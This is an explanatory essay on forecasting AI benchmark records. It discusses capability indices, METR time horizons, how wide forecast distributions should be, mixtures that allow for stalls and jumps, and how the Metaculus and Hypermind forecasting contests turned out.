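
Pimpale and colleagues had to rely on Elo ratings because no single benchmark covers the whole range from early to recent models. GPT-2 scores zero on FrontierMath, and two recent models may both get nearly everything right on an older test. Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers solved this by joining many benchmarks into one scale, which Epoch publishes as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho and colleagues describe the calculation. The score of a model on a benchmark is

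score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. The researchers fitted all these values at once to 1,324 scores, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Adding the same number to every C and D changes nothing, so they set the difficulty of one old test, WinoGrande, to zero. They also set its α to 1, which fixes the size of a unit. On this scale the first GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. (The published index has different units.)

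Although the calculation doesn't use dates, the capability of the best models rose in a nearly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A forecaster can extend that line and convert the result into a score. Suppose the best current model scores 50% on some benchmark. A year's progress would bring the record to σ(3 × 0.55), or 84%, if the benchmark's α is 3, and to 70% if it is 1.5.

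The method works best on benchmarks with many scores. On new, hard benchmarks, most scores are near zero, on the flat part of the S-curve. Ho and colleagues think that the fit then overestimates the difficulty, which would make forecasts for these tests too low. A single capability index also doesn't capture specialisation. Recent Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability implied, and worse on a test that involves images. A forecast of a coding record based on the index could therefore be too low, and Ho and colleagues suggest that extrapolating from the benchmark's own scores may be better in such cases.

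Ho and colleagues also tested what someone extending the line in September 2024 would have predicted for the following year. The forecast was slightly too low. OpenAI introduced reasoning models that month with o1, and every model that raised the frontier afterward was a reasoning model. Ho and colleagues chose the date because it was about the worst possible time to extend the old trend, so the small error is fairly good evidence for the method.

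The researchers used a computer to find the point where the slope changed most, and it placed the break in April 2024. The frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before then and 0.689 a year afterwards. That is 1.95 times as fast, just under the threshold of 2 they had set for calling something an acceleration. The evidence for this break is not overwhelming, because the same procedure reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average when they ran it on artificial data without one. METR's time horizons support the break by showing a similar change at about the same time, though largely for the same models. The break came some months before the first reasoning model, so reasoning models can't be the whole explanation.

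The break has a fairly small effect on a forecast one year ahead. Using 0.689 instead of 0.55 in the example above raises the forecast from 84% to 89%. The gap in capability keeps growing in longer forecasts, and the gap in scores would grow too on a test with a higher ceiling.

By late 2026 there were signs of a second acceleration. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveats that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow and that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic removed most of the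 evidence METR had found most useful, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

Public records may not have sped up by as much. The 1.9 includes models that Anthropic had not released, and the company's earlier estimate without the newest of them was 1.7. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could also fit one large jump from Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. The two explanations put today's frontier in about the same place but lead to different forecasts for next year. After a single jump, the forecast would extend the old slope from a higher starting point, whereas a faster pace would also make the slope steeper.

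### METR's time horizons and the choice of window

METR's time horizon has no maximum, so its trend has no midpoint or ceiling to estimate. METR has a model attempt each task several times and fits an S-curve to the results, with task length in place of the date:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a skilled human takes to do the task, β is how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon.

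*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. An exponential trend fitted the data much better than a straight line did. If the horizon is h₀ today and the doubling time is d days, then after n days it is

h = h₀ · 2^(n/d)

The doubling time depends on which models are included. In January 2026, METR calculated it for three periods. Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes. The end of 2026 is 402 days after that release.

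| Models included | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | about 22 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | about 45 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 120 hours |

The longest forecast is more than five times the shortest, even though all three use the same starting model and formula. A long window contains more models, so one odd result matters less, but it averages over a period when progress may have been slower. A short window follows the recent pace but relies on only a handful of models. The doubling time in the middle row is close to the 4 and 4.5 months that two forecasters adopted in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

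Even with the window fixed at 2023 onward, the confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, which gives a forecast of 30 to 72 hours for the end of 2026. The choice of tasks affects the forecast about as much. On METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, which gives 29 hours from the same starting point. When METR changed the tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones made the line steeper, though the models hadn't changed.

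The unit of measurement may also explain part of the fast pace since 2024. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI systems. Outside that range, difficulty rose regularly with task length. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

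The best models crossed that easy stretch in 2024. On METR's newer tasks, the horizon rose more than tenfold in nine months, from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o (May 2024) to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). In the nine months after that, up to Claude Opus 4.5, it rose only about fivefold, a doubling time of roughly 113 days. A rate calculated from two models is rough, but it suggests that a doubling time of 89 days is too short for a forecast that starts at five hours. Doubling every 113 days would put the horizon at about 63 hours at the end of 2026. That rate is still faster than the trend since 2023, so Fithian's finding doesn't fully explain the acceleration.

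The next record holder was Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, longer than the 7 to 10 hours that the three trends in the table had reached by then. But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range includes all three trends, so the estimate didn't settle which one was right.

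### Horizons above 16 hours

An interval this wide is to be expected when a model can do most of the tasks it is given, because METR needs many tasks that are too hard for the model to estimate its horizon precisely. The set METR introduced in January 2026 had only 31 tasks estimated to take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of them and used estimates for the rest. None was longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. All three forecasts for the end of 2026 are above that limit, so METR could not have used this set of tasks to tell which was right.

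Near the limit, reasonable choices in the analysis can change the record by hours. In March 2026 METR tried several of them on Claude Opus 4.6:

| Change to the calculation | Effect on the 50% horizon of about 12 hours |
|---|---|
| Leave out the publicly available tasks | Falls to 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | Falls to about 9 hours |
| Correct for errors in the task lengths | Might fall by about 30%, possibly by 0 to 60% |

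The first of these effects comes almost entirely from a few machine-learning problems in RE-Bench, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems, and METR thinks the scores are genuine. But a handful of tasks accounted for 40% of the estimated horizon.

The second effect seems backwards, because giving a model extra successes shortens its horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very short tasks. The curve has only two parameters, so it can fit those failures only by sloping gently over its whole length, which makes it reach 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve can be steeper and cross 50% at a shorter length.

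The errors in estimated task lengths are also large. METR found that about 80% of its researchers' estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the longest estimates are likely to be those whose lengths METR overestimated most, which makes the strongest models look better than they are, so a trend can bend upwards near the top of the task set even if the models are improving at a constant rate.

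In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) advised readers not to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. People forecasting the record can't easily follow this advice, because differences of that size can decide how a forecasting question resolves. These differences are also mostly noise, which no trend line can predict.

METR published a new version of its chart on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new chart includes much longer tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

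The trend therefore depends on the kind of task as well as its length. METR had already found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the same is true of real research. He writes that the length of task that AI systems at OpenAI complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's extrapolated trend implied. This is an objection to using the trend to predict what AI can do at work, but it doesn't affect a forecast of METR's own figure as long as METR keeps measuring the same sort of task. If METR counts more open-ended tasks towards the horizon, the published record could grow more slowly than the old trend, or even fall, while the models continue to improve.

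## How wide should the distribution be, and how is a wide tail built?

A trend line gives the centre of a forecast. The forecaster still has to decide how much probability to put near that centre and how much to keep for surprises. These decisions are separate, because a distribution can have a narrow body, with most of its probability within a few points of the centre, and still have wide tails.

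### A wide body and a wide tail

Suppose a forecast centres on a record of 12.7% and the record turns out to be 50.3%, as happened with MATH in June 2022. The table compares three distributions a forecaster could have centred on 12.7%. Two are normal distributions, or bell curves, which put about two thirds of the probability within one standard deviation of the centre. The third is a Student t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails. Its scale sets the width, and its degrees of freedom set the weight of the tails, with fewer degrees of freedom making them heavier.

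| | Normal, standard deviation 5 | Normal, standard deviation 10 | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom, scale 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 50%, in points either side | 3.4 | 6.7 | 3.8 |
| Middle 90% | 8.2 | 16.4 | 11.8 |
| Middle 99% | 12.9 | 25.8 | 29.2 |
| Log score if the record is 12.7% | −2.53 | −3.22 | −2.61 |
| Log score if the record is 50.3% | −30.8 | −10.3 | −8.6 |

The t curve has almost the same body as the narrow normal curve, but its middle 99% is wider than that of the normal curve with twice the standard deviation. It scores 0.08 worse than the narrow curve when the result lands at the centre of the forecast, and at most 0.16 worse, when the forecast misses by 5 points. It scores better than the narrow curve once the miss exceeds about 8.4 points.

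The curves differ so much in the tails because the normal density falls much faster than the t density. If z is the miss divided by the scale, the log score of a normal curve drops by z²/2 from its value at the centre. For the narrow normal curve, z is 7.5, so the drop is 28. The log score of the t curve drops by 2 ln(1 + z²/3), which is only 6 at the same z.

If the narrow normal curve described the odds exactly, the heavier-tailed t curve would lose 0.07 per question on average. But it gains 22 on a surprise of this size, so it does better overall if such surprises happen more than once in about 320 questions. Doubling the standard deviation instead would lose 0.32 per question and protect less well against such surprises.

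Still, −8.6 is a bad score. A forecaster who spread the probability evenly from 0% to 100% would have scored −4.61, while the t curve gave only about a 1 in 400 chance of a record of 50.3% or higher. The t curve is also symmetric, so it puts 4% of its probability on benchmark scores below 0%. It reduces the penalty for a forecast with the wrong centre, but knowing how jumps happen would help more.

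A t curve can be justified without hindsight. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) studied how the costs of 53 technologies fell over time. They assumed that the logarithm of a cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock, and that the shocks accumulate. A forecaster who has seen m yearly changes has to estimate both the average change and the typical size of a shock. The forecast errors then follow a t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, even if the shocks are normal. Three degrees of freedom correspond to four past changes, and many benchmarks have no more history than that.

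Their formula also shows how errors grow with the length of the forecast. For a forecast τ years ahead, the expected squared error, in units of the estimated squared shock, is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the bracket comes from shocks that accumulate, and τ²/m comes from the error in the estimated slope. The two terms are equal when τ = m, so new shocks and a wrong slope add equal uncertainty when a forecast looks as far ahead as the data go back. When Farmer and Lafond tested the model on past costs of technologies such as chemicals and solar panels, they found little evidence of tails heavier than it implies. It would be risky to assume the same for benchmark records, because a single new AI model can change a record overnight.

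### Where the spread comes from

Suppose a benchmark's record is 40% and the trend is a rise of 1.2 a year in log-odds. A score of 40% has log-odds of −0.41, so the forecast for a year from now is 0.79, or a score of 69%. Suppose also that past records have scattered around the trend line with a standard deviation of 0.3. In a normal distribution, 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, which here is 0.49 on either side of 0.79. Converted back to scores, the 90% interval runs from 57.5% to 78.4%.

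This interval is too narrow, because it treats the line as known exactly and certain to continue. Forecasters can make an even worse mistake by using the shaded band that statistical software draws around a fitted line. The band shows how precisely the data determine the line. *prediction intervals via MC*, a page of teaching code, demonstrates this by drawing many lines with slightly different coefficients. The resulting band looks narrow beside the scattered data because it leaves out the scatter. If s is the scatter, n the number of results, d the distance in time from the middle of the data to the forecast date, and S the sum of the squared distances of the results from that middle, then

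variance of the line = s²(1/n + d²/S)

variance of a future score = s²(1 + 1/n + d²/S)

The extra 1 is the scatter of the future score itself, which past data can't remove. With 100 results spread evenly over the past two years, the 90% confidence interval for the line in the example would run from 65% to 73%, and the 90% prediction interval for a new score from 57% to 79%. *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016), a post on a statistics blog, explains that a confidence interval concerns the estimated parameters, while a prediction interval should cover everything that can make the future value differ from the forecast.

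For a benchmark record, that includes at least five things. The sizes below are illustrative.

| Source of spread | Assumption | Standard deviation in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter around the trend | As in past records | 0.30 |
| Uncertain level and slope | Ten results over the past two years | 0.31 |
| Choice of window | Three reasonable windows give slopes of 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5 | 0.30 |
| A break in the trend | 15% chance that the pace doubles in mid-year, 15% that progress stops then | 0.33 |
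| Resolution | The accepted score may be 5 points higher or lower than expected | 0.23 |

Because the sources are independent, the total is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 0.66. That is more than twice the scatter alone, though none of the other four sources is much larger than the scatter.

Ordinary statistical forecasts often omit most of these sources. *Prediction intervals too narrow*, a post by statistician Rob Hyndman, reports a test of exponential smoothing, a standard method that gives recent data more weight. Its nominal 95% intervals contained only 71% to 87% of later values. If the errors were roughly normal, their true spread was 1.3 to 1.9 times the spread implied by the intervals. Hyndman attributes this to intervals usually accounting for random error but not for uncertainty about the parameters, the model, and whether the past pattern will continue. *Prediction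 Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) gives the same general reason, that forecasts of new data are often less accurate than the fit to old data suggests.

### Using past forecast errors

With a backtest, the forecaster doesn't have to estimate each source of uncertainty separately. They make year-ahead forecasts from several past dates, preferably for similar benchmarks too, and use the typical error in log-odds as the standard deviation.

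Suppose the typical error is 0.8. The 90% interval then runs from 37% to 89%. The record is already 40% and can't fall, so the lower end has to be 40%. The 6.7% of probability that the curve put below 40% moves to exactly 40% and becomes the chance that nobody sets a new record. The interval of 40% to 89% extends 29 points below the median and 20 points above it, because a given change in log-odds covers fewer points near the top of the scale.

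A figure of 0.8 seems reasonable. The better methods that Pimpale and colleagues tested missed by 8 to 10 points, which is roughly 0.4 to 0.5 in log-odds around a score of 69%. Some of those forecasts covered only two months, so a larger error over a full year would not be surprising. Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster have larger shocks, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement, or 0.93 for an improvement of 1.2. This is only a rough check, because none of their technologies improved that fast and log costs aren't log-odds, but it supports 0.8 rather than 0.3.

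The upper end of the interval also depends on the highest score the test allows. If faulty items limit scores to 92%, the forecaster should replace ln(y/(1 − y)) with ln(y/(0.92 − y)), which lowers the upper end from 89% to 83%. If the highest possible score is uncertain, the forecaster can compute the distribution for several values and weight the results.

When the question asks for a date, the same uncertainty gives a range that extends further on the late side. Going from 40% to 90% requires a gain of 2.6 in log-odds, which takes 2.2 years at the expected pace of 1.2 a year, 1.4 years at 1.8 a year, and 4.3 years at 0.6 a year. Equal errors in the slope therefore bring the date forward by about nine months or delay it by more than two years. The forecasts of Pimpale and colleagues are skewed in the same way. Their estimate for a score of 90% on Cybench was December 2026, with a 95% range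 from April 2026 to April 2029. A symmetric range of dates usually means that the forecaster hasn't allowed for a slow trend.

### How often records jump or stall

A backtest can only include the kinds of surprise that happened during the period it covers. Facebook's *Uncertainty Intervals*, part of the documentation for its forecasting program Prophet, calls future changes in the trend the biggest source of uncertainty. Prophet assumes that these changes will resemble those in the series so far. This is sensible for a long series, but for a benchmark with six records and a steady trend, it would mean forecasting no changes. The forecaster therefore has to estimate the rate of surprises from other benchmarks.

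Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, collected 1,552 improvements in the records of 435 benchmarks, up to November 2021. They measured each improvement in log-odds and fitted

ln(size of the kth improvement) = a + b · ln k + error

On average, a was −1.5 and b was −0.57, so a typical first improvement was about 0.21 and a typical tenth about 0.06. Starting from 50%, these are gains of about 5 points and 1.4 points. The error had a standard deviation of about 1 in this logarithm, so the top of a 95% range was about 54 times the bottom. About 2% of improvements were more than 7.4 times the expected size. Erdil and Sevilla round this to one improvement in 50 being ten times as large as recent ones, but their model implies about one in 100.

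This rate is per improvement, so its effect over a year depends on how often the record changes. If the record in the example rises five times a year, there is about an 11% chance that at least one of those improvements is more than 7.4 times the typical size. The five improvements average 0.24, but the typical one is about 0.15 because a few large ones pull the average up. An outsized jump would be at least 1.1 and typically about 1.4, which is more than the record gains in a normal year.

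In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) used a program to group 1,079 whole record histories by the shape of their curves. The histories came from 654 benchmarks in language and computer vision.

| Shape of the record's history | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early growth, then little or none | 378 | 35% |
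| A long flat stretch, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

These shares cover a benchmark's whole history, not a single year. If a typical history lasted three years, a 22% chance of a burst over that time would mean about 8% a year, close to the estimate from Erdil and Sevilla's data. The groups include only histories with at least five entries spanning at least a year, which leaves out tests that researchers tried once and dropped. Of the 3,765 benchmarks in the collection, only about half had results from three or more dates.

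A record can stay flat because systems have stopped improving, researchers have lost interest, or scores have reached the ceiling, and each cause calls for a different forecast. The forecast for a neglected test may need to include a large chance of no new record, even if current models would easily beat the existing one. Loss of interest is much less likely for a test that every large developer reports. When scores are at the ceiling, there is little room for a jump.

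New benchmarks are especially prone to early jumps. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the record rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the first paper, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds and nearly as large as the one on MATH. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) plots the histories of several popular benchmarks on a common scale, from the first result to human performance. Models took decades to reach the human level on older tests but only a few years on newer ones. They saturated GLUE, a collection of language tasks, within a year, although its creators had described solving it as beyond the methods of the day. Steinhardt used these curves when he judged that progress on MATH would slow after its first large gain.

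Scores can also stay low for longer than expected. Kiela and colleagues describe ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, for which people wrote examples that fooled existing models. Models that scored above 90% on older tests of the same skill stayed below 50% on its later rounds. But we can't estimate how common such cases are from the ones we remember, because people remember LAMBADA for its jump. The larger collections are a better basis for the weights, even though they end before the current generation of models.

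*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language benchmarks and rated 29 as highly saturated, meaning that the top models' scores were too close to tell apart reliably. The share was already 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and was 55% among those over five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. Hiding the test questions made no clear difference either, but only four of the benchmarks hid them.

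The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues measured noise. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its estimated error, but calculated that error as though each test had only the square root of its actual number of questions. They did this to keep a few huge tests from dominating the results. For a test with 500 questions and top scores of 92% and 90%, their saturation index is 0.95 out of 1 (very high), but it would be 0.29 (low) with the real number of questions. When they used the real number for all 60 benchmarks, the ranking stayed similar, but fewer than one in five benchmarks kept the same label.

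The index also doesn't measure how close scores are to 100%. Five models can all be stuck near 40%, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation, and a new training method can then raise the record sharply. So a forecaster should check the score before taking "saturated" to mean "unlikely to rise".

Tests compiled by experts may stay useful longer. Akhtar and colleagues found them less saturated than other tests of similar age, though they caution that age may explain some of the difference.

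Unclear rules can also produce an apparent jump. Suppose a new model scores 60% in a standard set-up and 95% with software its developer designed for it. If the question doesn't say which set-up counts, the forecast needs two peaks, 35 points apart.

### Adding a stall and a jump

A forecaster can put these possibilities into a mixture, which gives each course of events its own distribution and a weight. For the example benchmark, a reasonable mixture has three parts:

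- No new record, with a weight of 10%. The record stays at 40%.
- Ordinary progress, with a weight of 80%. The log-odds centre on 0.79, with a standard deviation of 0.5.
- A jump, with a weight of 10%. The log-odds centre on 2.2 (a score of 90%), which is 1.4 above the trend, with a standard deviation of 0.8.

Ordinary progress has a standard deviation of 0.5 here because the backtested 0.8 already included some stalls and jumps. Keeping 0.8 and adding separate cases for them would count the same surprises twice. The full mixture has a standard deviation of 0.78, almost the same as the single curve's, but it distributes the probability differently.

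| | Scatter only (0.3) | Backtested error (0.8) | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of no new record | under 0.01% | 7% | 11% |
| Middle 50% | 64–73% | 56–79% | 59–77% |
| Median | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Peak of the curve above 40% | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Chance of a record above 90% | under 0.01% | 4% | 5% |
| Chance of a record above 95% | under 0.01% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

The median barely moves, because the stall and the jump have equal weights and cancel out. The stall alone would have lowered it to 67%, and the jump alone would have raised it to 70%. The mixture has a narrower body than the single wide curve, but it makes a record above 95% about five times as likely.

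It is better to report the median and the chance of no new record than to report the mode. If the question resolves in whole points, the most likely single score in the mixture is 40%, with a probability of 11%, compared with about 3% for each score near 71%. Reporting 40% as the best guess would mislead anyone who took it for the centre of the forecast. The single wide curve peaks at 75%, six points above its median, only because equal steps in log-odds cover fewer points at higher scores.

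A mixture is also easier to update than a t curve. A score of 45% published next month would rule out the stall and raise the other two weights to 89% and 11%. News that a developer has solved a hard part of the test would be a reason to raise the weight of the jump and leave ordinary progress as it is.

The weights are rough, because the data behind them are consistent with a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of a jump, and the rate of jumps may have changed since 2021. Raising the chance of a jump from 10% to 15%, at the expense of ordinary progress, increases the chance of a record above 90% from 5% to nearly 8% but raises the median by less than a point. The weights therefore need careful attention mainly when the forecast is used to prepare for a record above 90%.

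### Does a very wide forecast say anything?

A wide forecast can still separate likely scores from unlikely ones, though not all do. If the probability is spread evenly from 40% to 100%, every score in that range is equally likely, and a record above 90% gets a 17% chance. The mixture covers the same range but gives such a record only a 5% chance, and puts half its probability between 59% and 77%.

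Log scores show what this is worth. Assume that the mixture describes the true odds and that the question resolves in whole points. The average scores would then be:

| Forecast | Average log score |
|---|---|
| Mixture | −3.8 |
| Single curve with the backtested error | −3.9 |
| Even spread from 40% to 100% | −4.1 |
| Even spread from 0% to 100% | −4.6 |
| Single curve with scatter only | −6.0 |

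On average, the narrow curve does worse than a forecast that ignores even the current record, although it looks the most informative. It does well in most years but loses far more in years with a stall or a jump. The mixture beats the single wide curve by only about 0.1, even though the comparison favours it by assuming that its weights are right. Most of the benefit therefore comes from using a realistic error. Modelling the cases separately matters mainly to people who need the probability of an extreme result.

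The objection is right that protection against surprises should lower the score as little as possible when the record falls near the center of the forecast. In the MATH example, a forecaster could have kept 95% of the probability in the narrow normal curve and spread the other 5% evenly from 0% to 100%. This would have lowered the score by only about 0.04 if the record had been 12.7%. At 50.3%, it would have scored −7.6 instead of the narrow curve's −30.8, and would also have beaten the wider normal curve and the t curve.

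## How did the forecasting contests of 2019 to 2022 turn out?

The forecast of 12.7% for MATH came from a contest that Steinhardt's research group held on Hypermind in 2021. People also forecast benchmark records in two other contests, the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In all three, scores on most benchmarks rose faster than the forecasters expected.

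### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned this tournament in 2019. Its 111 questions covered benchmark records, computing hardware, the number of new papers in various machine learning fields, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. The forecasts were for dates between six months and more than six years ahead. Hypermind ran the same questions in parallel under a contract that Open Philanthropy reports as worth $121,124.

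By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, worked out where each answer fell in the pooled Metaculus forecast when the question closed. If forecasts are calibrated, the answers spread evenly over the percentiles, with a tenth of them below the 10th and half below the median. Prieto could not detect any departure from this pattern over all 69 questions. But forecasters had underestimated benchmark records and overestimated hardware and the number of papers, and these errors cancelled out. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, though this could be chance.

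Prieto considers the possible explanation that AI improved quickly on well-defined tests while its effects on the wider world lagged, but has doubts because some of the other questions had little to do with AI. One set concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations, and some of the fastest don't contain the graphics chips that AI systems use. The number of papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of a field.

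Prieto also measured accuracy using Metaculus' log score, which compares the probability density a forecast gave the result with the density of an even spread over the question's range. A forecast no better than chance scores 0. The 69 forecasts in the tournament averaged 0.701, and about 70% of them beat chance. The average for all such questions on the site was 2.17. If the scores use natural logarithms, the typical tournament forecast gave the result about twice the density of an even spread, while the typical forecast on the site gave it almost nine times the density of an even spread.

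The gap may exaggerate how badly the tournament's forecasters did. Forecasts are scored against an even spread over the question's range, which the question's writer chooses. Doubling that range halves the density of the even spread, which adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the score of the same forecast. That is almost as much as the tournament's average score. Prieto suggests two other explanations, that the questions were harder than usual or that people put less care into them, despite the prize money.

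Forecasts for dates about two years away scored no worse than forecasts for dates less than a year away, but the evidence for this is weak. The 95% interval for the effect of distance on the score was −0.002 to 0.002. If Prieto measured distance in days, an extra year could have lowered the score by up to 0.73.

When forecasts were too optimistic, they tended to be far too optimistic. More than half of the results below the median were also below the 10th percentile, compared with the one in five expected from calibrated forecasts. This could mean that the distributions were too narrow on the low side, or that their centres were too high, as we know they were for the hardware and paper questions. Prieto found no common cause behind the largest misses, and no new paper had raised the record just before the deadline in any of them.

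Metaculus had run an earlier series of AI questions in late 2019 and early 2020, with a mix of its top forecasters and AI safety experts. On the 11 numerical questions with results, their average log score was 1.766, much better than in the later tournament. Prieto found no bias in these forecasts, but 11 questions are too few to look at benchmarks separately, so errors in opposite directions could have cancelled out here too. On 23 yes-or-no questions, the forecasters showed faint signs of too little confidence. The best correction would have doubled the log-odds of each forecast, turning 70% into about 85%, though the data are also just about consistent with no correction.

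### The Hypermind contest of 2021

In August and September 2021, about 60 to 70 Hypermind forecasters predicted the records on four benchmarks for 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH and MMLU, and the other two tested computer vision. In Something Something v2, the system has to recognise what people are doing with objects in short videos. The adversarial version of CIFAR-10 consists of small pictures with tiny changes designed to fool the system. The table gives the forecasts for 2022.

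| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Miss in points | Miss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +1.94 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | +0.45 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | +0.12 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | −0.18 |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the intervals had been right and the four results independent, two or more would have fallen outside only about 5% of the time. Adversarial CIFAR-10 was the only benchmark on which the record rose less than expected. Steinhardt found that worrying, because the benchmark measures how reliable a system is when someone tries to mislead it.

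Google published Minerva's score of 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the day the MATH question resolved. Had the question resolved a day earlier, the published record would have been 6.9%, and the same forecast would have been almost 6 points too high instead of 38 too low. If someone had tested OpenAI's davinci-002 in time, the record would have been 19.1%, about 6 points above the forecast. So the size of the miss depended heavily on the resolution date. But the forecasters were still wrong to expect the record to stay low for years.

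| Date | Forecast for MATH made in 2021 | Record |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| June 2024 | 31% | at least 69.6% |
| June 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% |

The last two records are lower limits, since a record can't go down. The 94.8% comes from Barnett's question, which resolved on 1 January 2025. Metaculus had its own question for June 2025, scheduled to resolve that August, but its page lists the question only as closed and waiting to be resolved. The 2021 forecast was at least 43 points too low, so the exact figure hardly matters for judging it. The forecasters expected scores on MATH to take four years to reach about the level they reached in one.

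Hypermind limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which may have made some intervals too narrow, but this can't explain the miss on MATH. Eli Lifland, who took part and later helped run the AI Digest survey, did not use the full width available. He thought that even with a freer choice of distribution shapes, 50.3% would very probably have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH record for 2026, using a tool without such limits. The June 2022 record was already at about the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast.

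Machine-learning researchers would probably have done no better, though the evidence is mostly hearsay because almost none of them wrote down a number. In 2021 Steinhardt found the Hypermind forecasts for MATH surprisingly high, and at least one person told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was far beyond what models could do. The blog Planned Obsolescence looked for similar advance predictions by other researchers and found none. It also reports Steinhardt's impression that he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues, so they may have been further off than he was.

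### The second round

Hypermind's forecasters could revise their predictions for 2023 until 14 August 2022, six weeks after Minerva appeared. They raised the median for MATH from 21% to 64.1%, and the result was 69.6%. Their distribution was narrower than Steinhardt's and still contained the result, so *AI forecasting two years in* credits them with the better forecast on that benchmark.

On MMLU, the forecasters' median was 72.5% and the result was 86.4%, far outside their distribution. The miss was 0.88 in log-odds, about twice as large as in 2022. They seem to have learned from the surprise on MATH only that the MATH record was higher than they had thought. The smaller surprise on MMLU, also caused by better language models, did not lead them to expect another. One commenter who had taken part skipped the MMLU question because they had seen GPT-4's result many months before OpenAI published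 it.

Metaculus set up parallel questions after the first round. On its page *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, it told forecasters that the 2022 result had been well outside Hypermind's intervals, which may have encouraged them to expect higher scores. Steinhardt's review shows that their medians from July 2022 held up well. The closing forecasts are a much weaker test. For MMLU, Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* gives a closing median of 86.6% and a 50% interval from 85.6% to 87.9%, very close to the result. But GPT-4's score had been public since March 2023, so forecasters were mostly judging whether anyone would beat it before the deadline.

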